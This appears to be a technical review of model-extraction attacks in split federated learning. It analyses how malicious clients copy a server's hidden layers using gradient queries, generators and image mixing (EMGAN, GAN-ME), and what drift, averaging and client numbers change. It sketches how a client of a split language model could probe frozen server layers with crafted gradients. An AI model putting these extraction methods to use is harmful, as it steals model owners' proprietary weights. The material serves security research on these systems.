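GAN-ME even did better against the changing CIFAR-100 target than against the fixed one at $N=4$ and $N=5$. At $N=4$, its score rose from 13.11% to 22.10%. It had twice as many queries against the changing target, which may explain the gain, because the generator converges slowly with a hundred classes. Li, Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, that a changing target makes the generated images more varied, and they built an attack that trains alongside the target to exploit this.

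The MobileNetV2 results fit this explanation less well, since Craft-ME lost only about two points at $N=5$ while GAN-ME lost 25. With VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, GAN-ME had higher accuracy at $N=5$ (40.03% against 35.58%) but lower fidelity (38.72% against 41.32%). So the generator's ability to adapt gave GAN-ME a large advantage in one of the three settings and no meaningful advantage in another, and GAN-ME was far behind in the third.

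Craft-ME could probably work better against a changing target if the attacker rechecked its images late in training, which neither study tried. The gradient for an image's chosen label is close to zero when the loss is small, so one more query per image would show whether the final model still agrees with the label. At 20 queries per image, 200,000 queries produce 10,000 images. The attacker could recheck all of them during the last two epochs, using 5% of its queries, and discard those whose labels no longer fit.

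### Drift or damage?

Besides gradient drift, the two cases differ because the attacker's queries damage a target that is still training. Li, Rakin and colleagues report that the attacks lower the target's accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and they attribute the poor surrogates to both this damage and inconsistent gradients.

Fidelity helps to separate the two because it compares the surrogate with the damaged target itself. At $N=5$, fidelity fell from 86.32% to 41.32% for the Craft-ME surrogate and from 84.33% to 11.87% for the GM-ME surrogate. If the target loses 2 or 3 points of accuracy, so does a perfect copy, but that loss alone can't make fidelity collapse. At $N=2$, Craft-ME lost less than 6 points of accuracy, and damage to the target could account for up to half of that.

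But the queries may harm the attack more than the target's overall accuracy suggests. This is an inference made here, not a finding of either study. In GM-ME, the attacker submits each image under all ten labels, and the server trains on every pair. The average loss over the ten labels is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 10%. The attack therefore trains the target to give the same output for every auxiliary image, so the target responds less and less to differences between them. Even up-to-date gradients may then reveal little about how the model treats the photographs it was built to classify.

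Craft-ME could suffer from a similar effect. The attacker changes an image to lower the loss for "cat" while the server changes its weights to lower the same loss. Some crafted images may have a small loss because the target has memorised them, not because they have anything in common with cats.

One result points to damage more than to drift. The attack produced a better surrogate when it started at epoch 160 than at epoch 120. GM-ME used only the gradients from the last few steps, so the earlier start shouldn't have made them any older, but it did give the attacker 40 more epochs to damage the target.

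SoftTrain-ME points the same way. With eight layers on the server, it reached 56.78% against the target trained from scratch, compared with 78.64% for Train-ME, which used the same images and ignored the gradients. In the fine-tuning case it had reached 71.32% with a fifth as many images. Soft labels based on old gradients should be no worse than random ones, and Gu and colleagues had found that randomly shuffled soft labels still helped a little. Here, though, the attacker sends real training images with false labels, which may blur exactly the distinctions it wants to copy. (Part of the gap to Train-ME may have a duller cause. Li, Rakin and colleagues rotated and flipped the images at random when training with ordinary labels, but not with soft labels.)

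A simple experiment could separate the effect of drift from the damage caused by training on the attacker's queries. The server would answer the queries but leave them out of its updates, so the weights would drift exactly as they do in honest training. Any remaining loss of fidelity would then come from drift and the small number of fresh gradients. Neither study reports such a test.

### When gradients stay consistent

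If the server never updates its part of the model, the right-hand side of the bound is zero, and a gradient from the first day is as useful as one from the last. False labels also don't damage frozen weights.

Li, Rakin and colleagues treat a very small learning rate as equivalent to frozen weights and count both as fine-tuning. But the last forty epochs of their training from scratch used a small rate, 0.0004, and gradient matching still failed unless the attacker discarded all but the last 10 steps. The queries also did damage, so the rate may not have been the only cause. Still, the strong results for GM-ME on fixed models do not show that the attack would work on a server that updates its weights slowly over many epochs.

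Adapters, now common with large language models, are a third case. Instead of changing all the weights of a pretrained model, the trainer freezes them and trains a small number of additional ones. In the most popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), these are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several split systems that use LoRA or other adapters, mainly to save memory and communication. One of them, Menos, relies on the base model staying frozen to reduce server memory use.

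How useful old gradients are in such a system depends on what the attacker wants to steal. If the base model is proprietary, nearly everything worth copying is in the frozen weights, and a gradient from any step describes them almost equally well. If the base model is public, the attacker can download it, so the only secret is the change made by fine-tuning, which is small compared with the whole model. A gradient from the first step contains nothing about that change, and one from halfway through describes only the part made by then.

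Attackers on the server's side can also lack the current weights, in their case the client's. Miao and colleagues, whose attacker has the public weights instead, call the difference between the two the fine-tuning gap. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier evidence that this gap is small enough that a server can use the original weights to predict the client's labels accurately.

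The gap may still be too large for gradient matching. To recover text, an attacker only has to pick the right word from a list, and a rough gradient is often enough for that. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for testing the privacy of split language models, Politis and Pappas (2026) added random noise to the gradients, with a standard deviation a tenth of the gradients' typical size. The attacker's recovery of tokens (words or pieces of words) only fell from 97.38% to 97.31%. No comparable test exists for GM-ME, but it failed with gradients only 50 steps old, which suggests that it tolerates much less error.

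### Has anyone extracted the server's part of a language model?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how well a client can copy the server-side part of a language model during split fine-tuning. Recent work on these systems mostly concerns the opposite danger, that the server or an eavesdropper could reconstruct the clients' text.

Liu and colleagues sort the attacks on split fine-tuning into seven classes:

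- reconstructing inputs from activations
- reconstructing labels from gradients
- combining both signals to reconstruct text
- finding out whether a record was in the training data
- inferring properties of the data
- poisoning the training data
- planting backdoors

None of the seven covers a client that copies the server's layers. The survey describes attacks that steal a model's function, but in those attacks the server copies the client's part of the model.

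*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reports the closest experiment on gradients. It splits GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model with 124 million weights, and compares an observer who sees only the activations with one who also sees the returned gradients. With the split after the sixth layer, the gradients raised the share of tokens recovered from 94.20% to 97.38%, and the share of 32-token passages recovered without error from 13.71% to 37.77%. The observer never tries to copy the server's layers. It also attacks the finished model, whose weights are fixed, and collects no gradients during training, so the experiment does not test the effect of drift.

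The lack of measurements is a real gap, because some of these systems look favourable to an attacker. Jin and colleagues give proprietary weights as one of two reasons for splitting a language model in the first place. Their training protocol uses the U-shaped split described earlier, and the server keeps its middle layers frozen. The client sends an activation $s_A$ and receives the output $s_B$ of the middle layers. It then computes the loss itself, sends back the gradient with respect to $s_B$, and receives

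$$\nabla_{s_A}\mathcal L = \left(\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial s_A}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{s_B}\mathcal L .$$

A dishonest client can replace $\nabla_{s_B}\mathcal L$ with any vector. If it sends a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it gets back the gradient of a single output number. It therefore sees the outputs of the hidden layers and their gradients in any direction it chooses, which is more than the clients in either study of split federated learning could see. Because the weights are frozen, the answers it collects also stay valid. Jin and colleagues do not test this, since they consider only a curious server and measure only how much text it recovers.

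Size is the obvious obstacle, because the middle of a language model has far more weights than the last five layers of VGG-11, and no one has shown that consistent gradients are enough at that scale. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) offers a partial comparison. In it, an attacker tries to recover a deliberately "locked" version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, by training a replacement to reproduce its outputs. The locked model stays frozen, and the attacker gets no gradients from it. Even the attack that used the least compute had not finished converging, and it had already used a non-negligible fraction of the compute needed to pretrain a comparable model from scratch. Recovery was more efficient with text close to the data used for locking, which the provider has and an attacker usually doesn't. Gradients cut the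 number of queries tenfold for an image classifier like VGG-11, but it is unknown whether they would reduce the compute needed here by a similar share.

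## Can an attacker keep up with a model that is still changing?

In the 2023 attacks, the attacker trains the surrogate only after the target has finished training. By then, the generator has converged on images that suit the final model, and those images are very similar. Li, Chen and colleagues regard this late start as a mistake, so their attack, EMGAN (Early-Mix-GAN), trains the surrogate alongside the target from the first epoch. When the target was a VGG-11 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with five layers on the server and no real images available to the attacker, EMGAN's surrogate reached 81.25% accuracy, compared with 45.45% for GAN-ME.

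### Training alongside the target

EMGAN keeps GAN-ME's image generator. In each training step, the attacker does the following:

1. It picks a batch of labels and generates an image for each.
2. It mixes some of these images with other images, in a way described below.
3. It runs the batch through the current client-side part and trains the surrogate for one step on the resulting activations and labels.
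4. It sends the same activations and labels to the server.
5. It carries the returned gradient back through its own layers to the generator, and changes the generator's weights so that the target's loss falls.

The surrogate and the generator therefore minimise different losses. Let $\hat S_\theta$ be the surrogate, $S$ the server-side part, $C$ the client-side part, and $x_\phi$ an image from a generator with weights $\phi$. The attacker solves

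$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L\big(\hat S_\theta(C(x_\phi)),\,y\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\phi\ \mathcal L\big(S(C(x_\phi)),\,y\big).$$

The attacker can compute the surrogate's loss by itself and needs the server only for the generator's loss. It uses each gradient for one update of the generator and then discards it, whereas in gradient matching the attacker stores gradients for the surrogate to reproduce. The surrogate therefore learns about the server's layers from gradients only through the generator's images.

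A label on a synthetic image is informative only if it matches the target's prediction. Early in training, the target's predictions are close to random, so many labels won't match them. In the published algorithm, the attacker updates the surrogate before the gradient comes back, so it never checks for a match. The attacker could instead wait for the gradient and drop the images whose labels don't match, much like the recheck suggested earlier for Craft-ME. Li, Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

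The server also trains on the attacker's images, so the target and the surrogate are trained on the same synthetic images with the same labels. This probably makes them more alike, though no experiment isolates this effect. A malicious server can also exploit ongoing training. In the feature-space hijacking attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the server returns forged gradients that steer the clients' layers towards outputs from which it can reconstruct private data.

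### Ten generators instead of one

Starting early gives the surrogate different images in different epochs, but Li, Chen and colleagues found that the images for each class were still almost identical within an epoch. GAN-ME had the same problem, known as mode collapse. A surrogate trained on thousands of nearly identical cat images learns little about where the target draws the boundary between cats and other classes.

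EMGAN therefore uses ten generators in turn. They have the same architecture but start from different random weights, so they tend to produce different images for the same label. Throughout training, images of the same class varied more with ten generators than with one.

Each generator gets only a tenth of the attacker's gradients, but that is still a large number. In the standard experiment, four honest clients share the training images, about 12,500 each. An attacker who sends as many examples per epoch as one honest client makes about 2.5 million queries over 200 epochs, or 250,000 per generator, compared with 100,000 in total for GAN-ME in the fine-tuning experiments.

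### Mixing images without confusing the target

An attacker can stretch a small set of images further by blending them. The usual method, Mixup, takes a weighted average of two images:

$$x = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{syn}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{real}}.$$

Mixup made the surrogate worse when applied directly to synthetic and real images. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to blended images that were unlike anything in the target's training data. The target had low confidence in the labels of these images, so the surrogate was learning labels that the target would not have predicted.

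ProperMix, their replacement, adds the second image without weakening the synthetic one, and cuts off any pixel value outside the permitted range of $-1$ to $1$:

$$x = \text{clip}\big(x_{\text{syn}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{real}},\,-1,\,1\big).$$

If a synthetic pixel is 0.8, the real one is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, Mixup gives 0.7, while ProperMix gives 1.1, which it clips to 1. The attacker draws $\alpha$ at random between 0.4 and 0.6 in each step. An attacker with no real images adds a second synthetic image instead and draws $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8.

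The more important change is that the attacker sends the blend itself to the server. The attacker then uses the returned gradient to adjust the generator until the target gives the blend the intended label.

In the printed algorithm, the blend takes the label of the synthetic image, and the photograph comes from elsewhere in the batch, so it usually shows something else. The generator may have to produce a pattern that makes the target see a cat when the attacker lays it over a half-strength truck. That is closer to making an adversarial image than to drawing a cat. (In the version without real images, the printed algorithm gives the blend the label of the weaker image, which looks like an indexing slip.)

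Li, Chen and colleagues found that the target was more confident about ProperMix blends than about Mixup blends, and that its confidence fell when $\alpha$ was too large. They conclude that ProperMix keeps the blends within the target's data distribution. But the attacker trains the generator to raise this confidence, so the confidence would rise whether or not the blends looked like photographs. The surrogate's accuracy on real test images is better evidence that the method works.

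### How much each component adds

Li, Chen and colleagues added the components one at a time, with five layers on the server ($N=5$).

| Attack | No real images | 50 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 45.45% (GAN-ME) | 71.71% (Train-ME) |
| With early learner | 74.06% | 76.45% |
| With one generator | already included | 79.47% |
| With ten generators | 75.45% | 80.53% |
| With ProperMix (full EMGAN) | 81.25% | 83.65% |
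| Target | 89.18% | 90.06% |

Some figures in their text differ from these. They describe the attack without data as losing 11% relative to the target, but the table gives a gap of 7.9 points. The 11% would fit a comparison with an undamaged model at about 92% accuracy. They also give the target's accuracy in the 50-image comparison as both 90.5% and 90.06%.

Without real images, the early learner accounts for 28.6 of the 35.8 points gained, but that may overstate the value of training the surrogate early. In the 2023 experiments on models trained from scratch, Li, Rakin and colleagues had GAN-ME start querying at epoch 160. Li, Chen and colleagues don't specify when the baseline here started. If it also started at epoch 160, EMGAN's generator had five times as many epochs of gradients, and some of the 28.6 points came from the extra gradients.

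The comparison is cleaner in the 50-image column, where the early learner uses no generator or gradients. It trains on the same 50 photographs as Train-ME but starts sooner, and gains 4.7 points. One plausible reason is that the client-side part keeps changing, so each photograph produces a slightly different activation in every epoch. This would make it harder for the surrogate to memorise 50 activations and stop learning. The components that use gradients add another 7.2 points.

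The gains from ten generators, 1.4 and 1.1 points, are less certain. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, and two training runs also differ because of their random starting weights. Li, Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gains from ProperMix, 5.8 and 3.1 points, are more convincing because they are larger. However, the team tested ProperMix only with ten generators, so it could help more or less with one.

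### Can a changing target make extraction easier?

In a further experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues trained two early learners, one against a target whose gradients stayed consistent and one against a target still in training. The surrogate of the changing target learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inconsistent gradients only harm the attacker.

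Surrogates that started 50, 100 or 150 epochs late improved quickly at first, then levelled off below the surrogate that had trained from the beginning.

One explanation is that a changing target makes the generator produce more varied images over the course of training. The other is that images from early epochs are easier to learn from and so prepare the surrogate for harder ones, an idea known as curriculum learning.

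The formula for the gradient suggests how a changing target could lead a generator to produce more varied images. Against a fixed target, the generator can find one image per class that the target classifies confidently. The gradient for that label then shrinks towards zero and barely updates the generator. If the target changes, the loss on that image can rise again, which pushes the generator to produce a new one.

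A toy example, not taken from the study, shows why the surrogate might benefit from the discarded images. Let each input be a pair of numbers $(u,v)$, and let the finished target call an input a cat whenever $u+v>0$. Suppose the final generator produces only $(2,0)$ for "cat" and $(-2,0)$ for "not cat". A surrogate that draws its boundary halfway between them calls an input a cat whenever $u>0$, and disagrees with the target on a quarter of all directions. Now suppose the generator had earlier produced $(0,2)$ for "cat" and $(0,-2)$ for "not cat". If the surrogate trained on all four points, the boundary halfway between the two groups would be $u+v=0$, the same as the target's.

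The older images help here because the finished target still gives them the same labels, even though it has changed since. If its label for $(0,2)$ had changed, that image would have moved the boundary in the wrong direction. Stored gradients go out of date much sooner than labels, so the benefit of more varied data may outweigh the harm from its age for labelled images but not for gradients.

The experiment doesn't establish that variety is the cause. Li, Chen and colleagues measured how much images varied with one generator and with ten, but did not compare the variety between changing and fixed targets. Unlike a fixed target, a changing one also learns from the attacker's images, and its client-side part changes, which may have helped the surrogate even in the 50-image test, where there were no synthetic images.

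A surrogate that starts late misses the early images, but it also trains for fewer epochs, and possibly at a much lower learning rate. The attacker's learning rate starts at 0.02 and drops by a factor of five at epochs 60, 120 and 160. If the delayed surrogates followed the same schedule, then for delays of 50, 100 and 150 epochs, the learning rates summed over the remaining epochs would be only 32%, 8% and 1% of the early learner's total. A surrogate with so little training left would level off early regardless of which images it saw.

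An attacker could test the explanations by saving every synthetic image and training new surrogates after the target is finished, using the same learning rates and number of steps for each. One surrogate would train on the images in their original order, another on the same images in random order, and a third on only those from the last epochs. If the shuffled images worked as well as the ordered ones, the curriculum explanation would be wrong. If the last images worked as well as the full set, variety would not matter.

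Research on ordinary distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's predictions, gives the curriculum explanation some indirect support. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu et al., 2024) examines students that learn from successive saved versions of the teacher. Its main test case is sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. The intermediate versions sped up learning and provably reduced the number of examples the student needed, while the finished teacher did not provide the same curriculum. An EMGAN surrogate also follows a model through its training, but it never receives that model's predictions, so the benefit may not carry over.

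In an earlier result, GAN-ME did better against a changing CIFAR-100 target than against a fixed one, at $N=4$ and $N=5$. Variety between epochs can't explain this either, because Li, Rakin and colleagues trained that surrogate only on images from the finished generator.

### When shifting images hurt

Images that keep changing can also destabilise a surrogate. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) examined an attack on a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only its predicted labels. The attacker trained several surrogates, and a generator to produce images on which they disagreed. Each generator update changed the images, and the surrogate's accuracy on real photographs swung up and down. It was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images can't tell which of these is the better point to stop.

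Nguyen and colleagues improved the attack by making the synthetic images shift less. Their generator learns patterns that remain useful from one round to the next and adapts them to the current surrogates in a few steps. The attack also retrains the surrogates on older synthetic images to preserve what they learned from them. It was more stable and up to 10.3% more accurate than the previous best.

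This doesn't contradict the EMGAN result, because EMGAN's images change as the target changes, while those from Nguyen and colleagues' generator change with the surrogates' current disagreements. But it does mean that more change isn't automatically better. Revisiting old images would also be riskier for an EMGAN attacker, since the target may now label them differently.

EMGAN probably avoids the worst swings because the surrogate's learning rate falls to 1/125 of its initial value, which makes its last updates small. That schedule assumes the attacker knows when training will end. If the owner stopped at epoch 50, the surrogate would still be making its largest updates. Li, Chen and colleagues at least report the surrogate's final accuracy, which is what an attacker would get. Li, Rakin and colleagues had reported the best accuracy reached at any point in training, but an attacker without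 test images could not have identified that point.

### Where the advantage runs out

EMGAN's lead over Train-ME shrinks as the attacker gets more real images. The table shows how much of that lead comes from starting early.

| Real images | Train-ME | Train-ME with early learner | EMGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1% of the training set) | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
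| 200 (0.4%) | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% |

With 200 images, starting early accounts for nearly half of the lead, and everything that depends on gradients adds only 1.3 points. (The early learner's accuracy with 50 images is 76.34% here and 76.45% in the component test.) Li, Chen and colleagues explain that augmentation matters less when real data are plentiful.

EMGAN reaches 81.25% without any real images, which is slightly better than Train-ME with 100 photographs and about two points worse than Train-ME with 200. So in this experiment, around 2.5 million gradient queries substituted for between 100 and 200 labelled photographs. That matters to a free-rider with no data to contribute, but much less to an ordinary participant, who would normally hold thousands of images and could run Train-ME on them.

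Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EMGAN also works less well when there are more classes or when the server holds more layers. They tested server-side parts of five to eight layers and found that giving the client fewer layers could effectively stop the attack. Each generator must learn an image for every label, so more classes leave fewer queries for each label. With a hundred classes, each label would get a tenth of the queries it gets on CIFAR-10.

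Li, Chen and colleagues list CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet among their datasets, but they publish accuracies only for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. They also don't test a surrogate with an architecture different from the target's. The attack would probably tolerate such a mismatch about as well as GAN-ME did, and much better than gradient matching, because it trains on labelled images and never compares gradients number by number.

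Starting early also has practical drawbacks. The attacker must join in the first epoch, before anyone knows whether the model will be worth stealing, and send synthetic images throughout training instead of only during the last forty epochs.

### Replications and successors

As of October 2026, no one outside the original group appears to have published a replication of EMGAN or a stronger gradient-based attack on a server-side part that is still training. This may be because split federated learning is little used. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had not yet been deployed in practice.

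In *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2025) also consider a client that steals from the server's owner, but their client copies and redistributes the layers it already holds and doesn't try to extract the hidden ones. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, Ahamed, Roy and Banerjee (2025) extracted models trained by ordinary federated learning, using prediction queries instead of gradients. They found that the copy's accuracy and fidelity depended closely on the number of queries. They also tried starting the surrogate from a pretrained model. An EMGAN attacker could do the same for the server-side layers, but neither study of split federated learning tested this.

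## What do more clients and uneven data change?

In federated training, honest clients keep changing the target while the attacker queries it. Published results suggest that extraction gets harder with more honest clients, if training lasts equally long, and easier when several malicious clients work together. Surrogates also improved in longer runs where only some clients took part in each epoch, but those experiments changed several conditions at once. Uneven data, where clients hold different classes, hurt the attacker most when it trained the surrogate only on its own classes.

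### What happens between two queries

How far the server's weights move between two queries depends on the variant of SFL. In the one that Li, Rakin and colleagues attacked, which Thapa and colleagues call SFLV2, the server updates its single set of weights after each client's batch, taking the clients in random order. Suppose that $M$ clients, including the attacker, each send one batch per round. If the attacker comes in position $p$ in one round and position $q$ in the next, the number of updates from other clients between its two queries is

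$$(M-p)+(q-1).$$

The number of updates from other clients between two consecutive attacker turns averages $M-1$ but can range from 0 to $2(M-1)$. With one attacker and ten honest clients, the average is ten and the maximum is twenty. Each update adds to the bound on drift given earlier, so gradients can go out of date after fewer queries when more clients join.

In SFLV1, each client has its own copy of the server's layers, so the attacker's copy changes only in response to the attacker's queries until the server next averages the copies. For example, suppose there are five clients, and each client's copy has a single weight that starts at 1. If the attacker's queries move its copy to 2 while the other four copies move to 1.2, the average is 1.36. The attacker's last gradients before the averaging reflect a weight of 2, which the shared model never had.

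If the server averaged the copies after every step instead, the result would be the same as a single step on the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w-\eta g_i) \;=\; w-\eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i .$$

Li, Chen and colleagues say they use SFLV1, but their printed algorithm follows the right-hand side of this equation. It combines the activations of all clients into one batch and updates one set of server-side weights. In that version, the server updates its weights once between consecutive queries, however many clients take part. If all batches are the same size, the attacker supplies $1/M$ of that update.

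Neither study ran the same experiment on both variants. GAN-ME did slightly better in the 2024 study than in the 2023 one, but the number of honest clients also fell from ten to four, so the difference doesn't show which variant is easier to attack.

A malicious server does not have this problem. Shabbir and colleagues point out that when clients in split learning take turns updating the same weights, a server reconstructing private data can treat them as one client with all their data.

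### Averaging the clients' layers

The clients' layers change abruptly between epochs, when averaging replaces every client's version, so the same photograph then produces a different activation. An attacker can keep its own layers fixed during an epoch, but it can't avoid the new average, which includes the other clients' changes.

*A deep cut into Split Federated Self-supervised Learning* (Przewięźlikowski, Osial et al., 2024) provides independent evidence that this replacement can do damage. It examined MocoSFL, a version of SFL for images without labels. Each MocoSFL client holds two versions of its layers, one that it trains and one that slowly follows the first, and the method relies on the two producing similar outputs. The averaging replaced only the trained version, so their outputs suddenly diverged. The problem grew with the number of layers on the client. With 5, 20 or 200 clients,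 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply when each client held more than seven layers. Averaging the slow versions too kept accuracy much higher.

Like the slow version, a surrogate has adapted to layers that the averaging then replaces. An EMGAN surrogate has to adjust after every epoch. Giving clients more layers should therefore make each adjustment larger, but it also leaves the attacker fewer layers to copy. The second effect seems to matter more, because EMGAN worked better when clients held more layers.

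Averaging also doesn't always cause trouble when the client-side part of the model is deep. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence Analysis of Split Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, trained ResNet-18 with labels and found that accuracy rose when clients held more of the model. MocoSFL's failure came from replacing one of two versions that had to match.

### Several malicious clients

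Li, Rakin and colleagues report that the returned gradients become more consistent as the number of malicious clients grows, though they give no figures. One reason may be that fewer honest updates come between malicious queries. With ten honest clients, SFLV2 makes an average of ten honest updates per malicious query when there is one attacker, but only two when there are five.

A group of clients can also collect more gradients before the weights move far. In the earlier toy example with fast drift, ten clients that pooled their queries could reduce the typical error from 0.048 to 0.021 if the drift stayed the same. One person might be able to run all ten clients unless the owner checks who joins.

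However, the drift would also change, because the malicious queries train the target too. A single attacker already lowered the target's accuracy, and a larger group would presumably lower it further. If the group keeps sending similar images with the same labels, the target may learn to fit them. Their gradients would then become small and steady, but they would come from a worse model. Finding out whether a larger group gets a better copy would require measuring the accuracy of both the surrogate and the target at each group size.

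### Do more clients help a single attacker?

Li, Chen and colleagues tested EMGAN with 5 to 50 clients, including the attacker. They write that the attack improves dramatically with more clients. In the larger systems, only a random selection of clients took part in each epoch, and training ran for more epochs to compensate. The last row is a control in which all ten clients took part in every epoch.

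| Clients | Share taking part per epoch | Epochs | Surrogate (target), 50 real images | Surrogate (target), no real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 83.65% (90.06%) | 81.25% (89.18%) |
| 10 | 50% | 400 | 87.93% (90.51%) | 79.37% (89.58%) |
| 20 | 25% | 800 | 87.76% (90.64%) | 85.03% (91.13%) |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2,000 | 87.99% (91.25%) | 87.66% (91.30%) |
| 10 (control) | 100% | 200 | 78.28% (89.11%) | 76.92% (88.33%) |

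(The text gives the share for 50 clients as 10%, which fits the design better, since it keeps five clients active at a time.)

Only the first and last rows have the same number of epochs and full participation. Between them, doubling the number of clients lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 5.4 points with real images and 4.3 points without them. The target's accuracy fell by less than one point in each case, so a weaker target explains only a small part of the drop. This is the best-controlled comparison of client numbers in either study, and it is evidence against the claim that more clients help the attacker.

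Even this comparison changes the amount of data each client holds as well as the number of clients. Dividing the training images among nine honest clients instead of four leaves each with about 5,600 instead of 12,500. If the attacker sends as many examples per epoch as an honest client, its queries fall by more than half. An attacker that could send more than its share might lose less, but it would also be easier to notice.

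Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger systems helped because the attacker took part less often. They calculate that it attacked in about 200 epochs in every run, but that with more clients these epochs were further apart, so the target changed more between attacks and the generator produced more varied images. To check this, they compared the control with the ten-client run of 400 epochs and reported a loss of about 3 points, although the loss was 2.5 points without real images and 9.7 points with them.

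The control suggests some benefit from longer runs with partial participation, because both ten-client runs have the same number of clients and the same expected number of attacking epochs. It doesn't establish that longer gaps cause the benefit. If they did, accuracy should rise steadily as the gaps grew. With 50 real images, accuracy rose by 4.3 points between 5 and 10 clients, then barely changed, although the average time between attacking epochs grew from two epochs to about ten. Without real images, accuracy first fell by 1.9 points and then rose. The drop may be due to chance, but Li, Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict it.

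More frequent averaging is another possible cause. With 50 clients, each holds only about 1,000 images, so an epoch is short. Over 2,000 epochs at 10% participation, the target trains on each image about 200 times, as in the five-client run, but the clients average their layers ten times as often. The layers therefore have less time to drift apart. That would give the attacker steadier activations, which is nearly the opposite of the benefit Li, Chen and colleagues propose.

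In the larger systems, the target also trains without the attacker in most epochs, which limits the damage from synthetic images. The attacker then gets better client-side layers, which had accounted for most of the success of attackers with real images. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the target gained only 1.2 and 2.1 points between 5 and 50 clients, while the surrogates gained 4.3 and 6.4. The learning rate may also matter. Li, Chen and colleagues don't say whether they stretched its schedule to fit the longer runs, and if they kept the 200-epoch schedule, the target would have changed very slowly for most of the 2,000 epochs.

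Han and colleagues kept the number of rounds at 200 and found that lower participation made training less stable and the model less accurate. In the longer runs by Li, Chen and colleagues, the target became slightly more accurate as participation fell, so the additional epochs or the smaller share of malicious updates must have outweighed any harm from lower participation.

Two more tests would help separate these causes. One would keep five clients and change only how often the attacker takes part. The other would run Train-ME, which uses no gradients, in each of the systems in the table. If Train-ME improved as much as EMGAN, the attacker would be benefiting from better client-side layers rather than from more varied synthetic images. Li, Chen and colleagues say they compared against Train-ME here, but their table doesn't include its results.

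### Uneven data make the target harder to train

Real clients rarely hold equal shares of every class. One hospital may see mostly heart disease and another mostly cancer. Each client's training pulls its layers towards its own classes, which is called client drift. Han and colleagues found that more uneven data made both variants of SFL slower to train and less accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *MultiSFL*, by Xia, Hu and colleagues, also describes forgetting, where a model loses some of what it learned from earlier data as it trains on new data.

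In SFLV2, uneven data could add to the drift that the attacker sees, because the server's weights would partly reflect the data of whichever client came just before. Suppose the target classifies images as cat or dog, and gives one image a cat probability of 0.5. If training on a client with mostly cats then raises this to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the gradient for the label "cat" becomes 40% shorter. A client with mostly dogs would have the opposite effect. The attacker can't correct for this because it doesn't know whose turn came before its own. Neither study measured the size of this effect.

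It is also unclear which variant owners would prefer for uneven data. Li, Chen and colleagues chose SFLV1 partly because earlier work by some of them had found that it handles such data better. Han and colleagues found that SFLV2 did better than standard federated learning when data were very uneven and there were many clients. Their SFLV1 is equivalent to standard federated learning because the server and the clients average equally often, so SFLV2 also did better than SFLV1. The two findings may be compatible if the earlier work also updated the server on all clients' data at once, since each update would then include every class that the active clients hold.

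### When the attacker lacks whole classes

Li, Rakin and colleagues tested Train-ME with an attacker that held images from only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With five layers on the server, the surrogate reached 46.75% accuracy with images from one class, 79.30% from two and 88.90% from five. With all ten classes, Train-ME had reached about 90%.

The trend is plausible, but the figures are too high if the attacker trained on so few labels. A surrogate trained only on the label "cat" will learn to predict "cat" for every image, which is correct for 10% of the test images. With two labels the limit is about 20%, and with five about 50%. Li, Rakin and colleagues don't explain how the surrogates exceeded these limits. The attacker may have had some images from the other classes.

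EMGAN's results with real images stay within the limits. Li, Chen and colleagues gave each client a random selection of classes, and the attacker had either 50 images from its own classes or none.

| Classes per client | Limit if the surrogate knows only these classes | Surrogate (target), 50 real images | Surrogate (target), no real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 19.49% (70.66%) | 65.47% (63.25%) |
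| 4 | 40% | 36.17% (84.77%) | 68.89% (77.11%) |
| 6 | 60% | 51.92% (86.22%) | 73.03% (80.54%) |
| 8 | 80% | 69.64% (87.63%) | 78.14% (85.31%) |
| 10 | 100% | 83.65% (90.06%) | 81.25% (89.18%) |

With two classes per client, an attacker with real images did 46 points worse than one without. Li, Chen and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the biased data. A more specific reason is that, in their printed algorithm, an attacker with real images takes the labels for its synthetic images from its 50 real images, so it never generates images of a class it doesn't hold. Without real images, the attacker picks labels at random from all ten classes.

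When a surrogate is trained on only two of the ten classes, more training makes it less likely to predict any of the other eight. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a class's score is $p_k - y_k$, and $y_k$ is zero for a missing class in every example. The gradient is therefore always positive, so every example pushes that class's score down.

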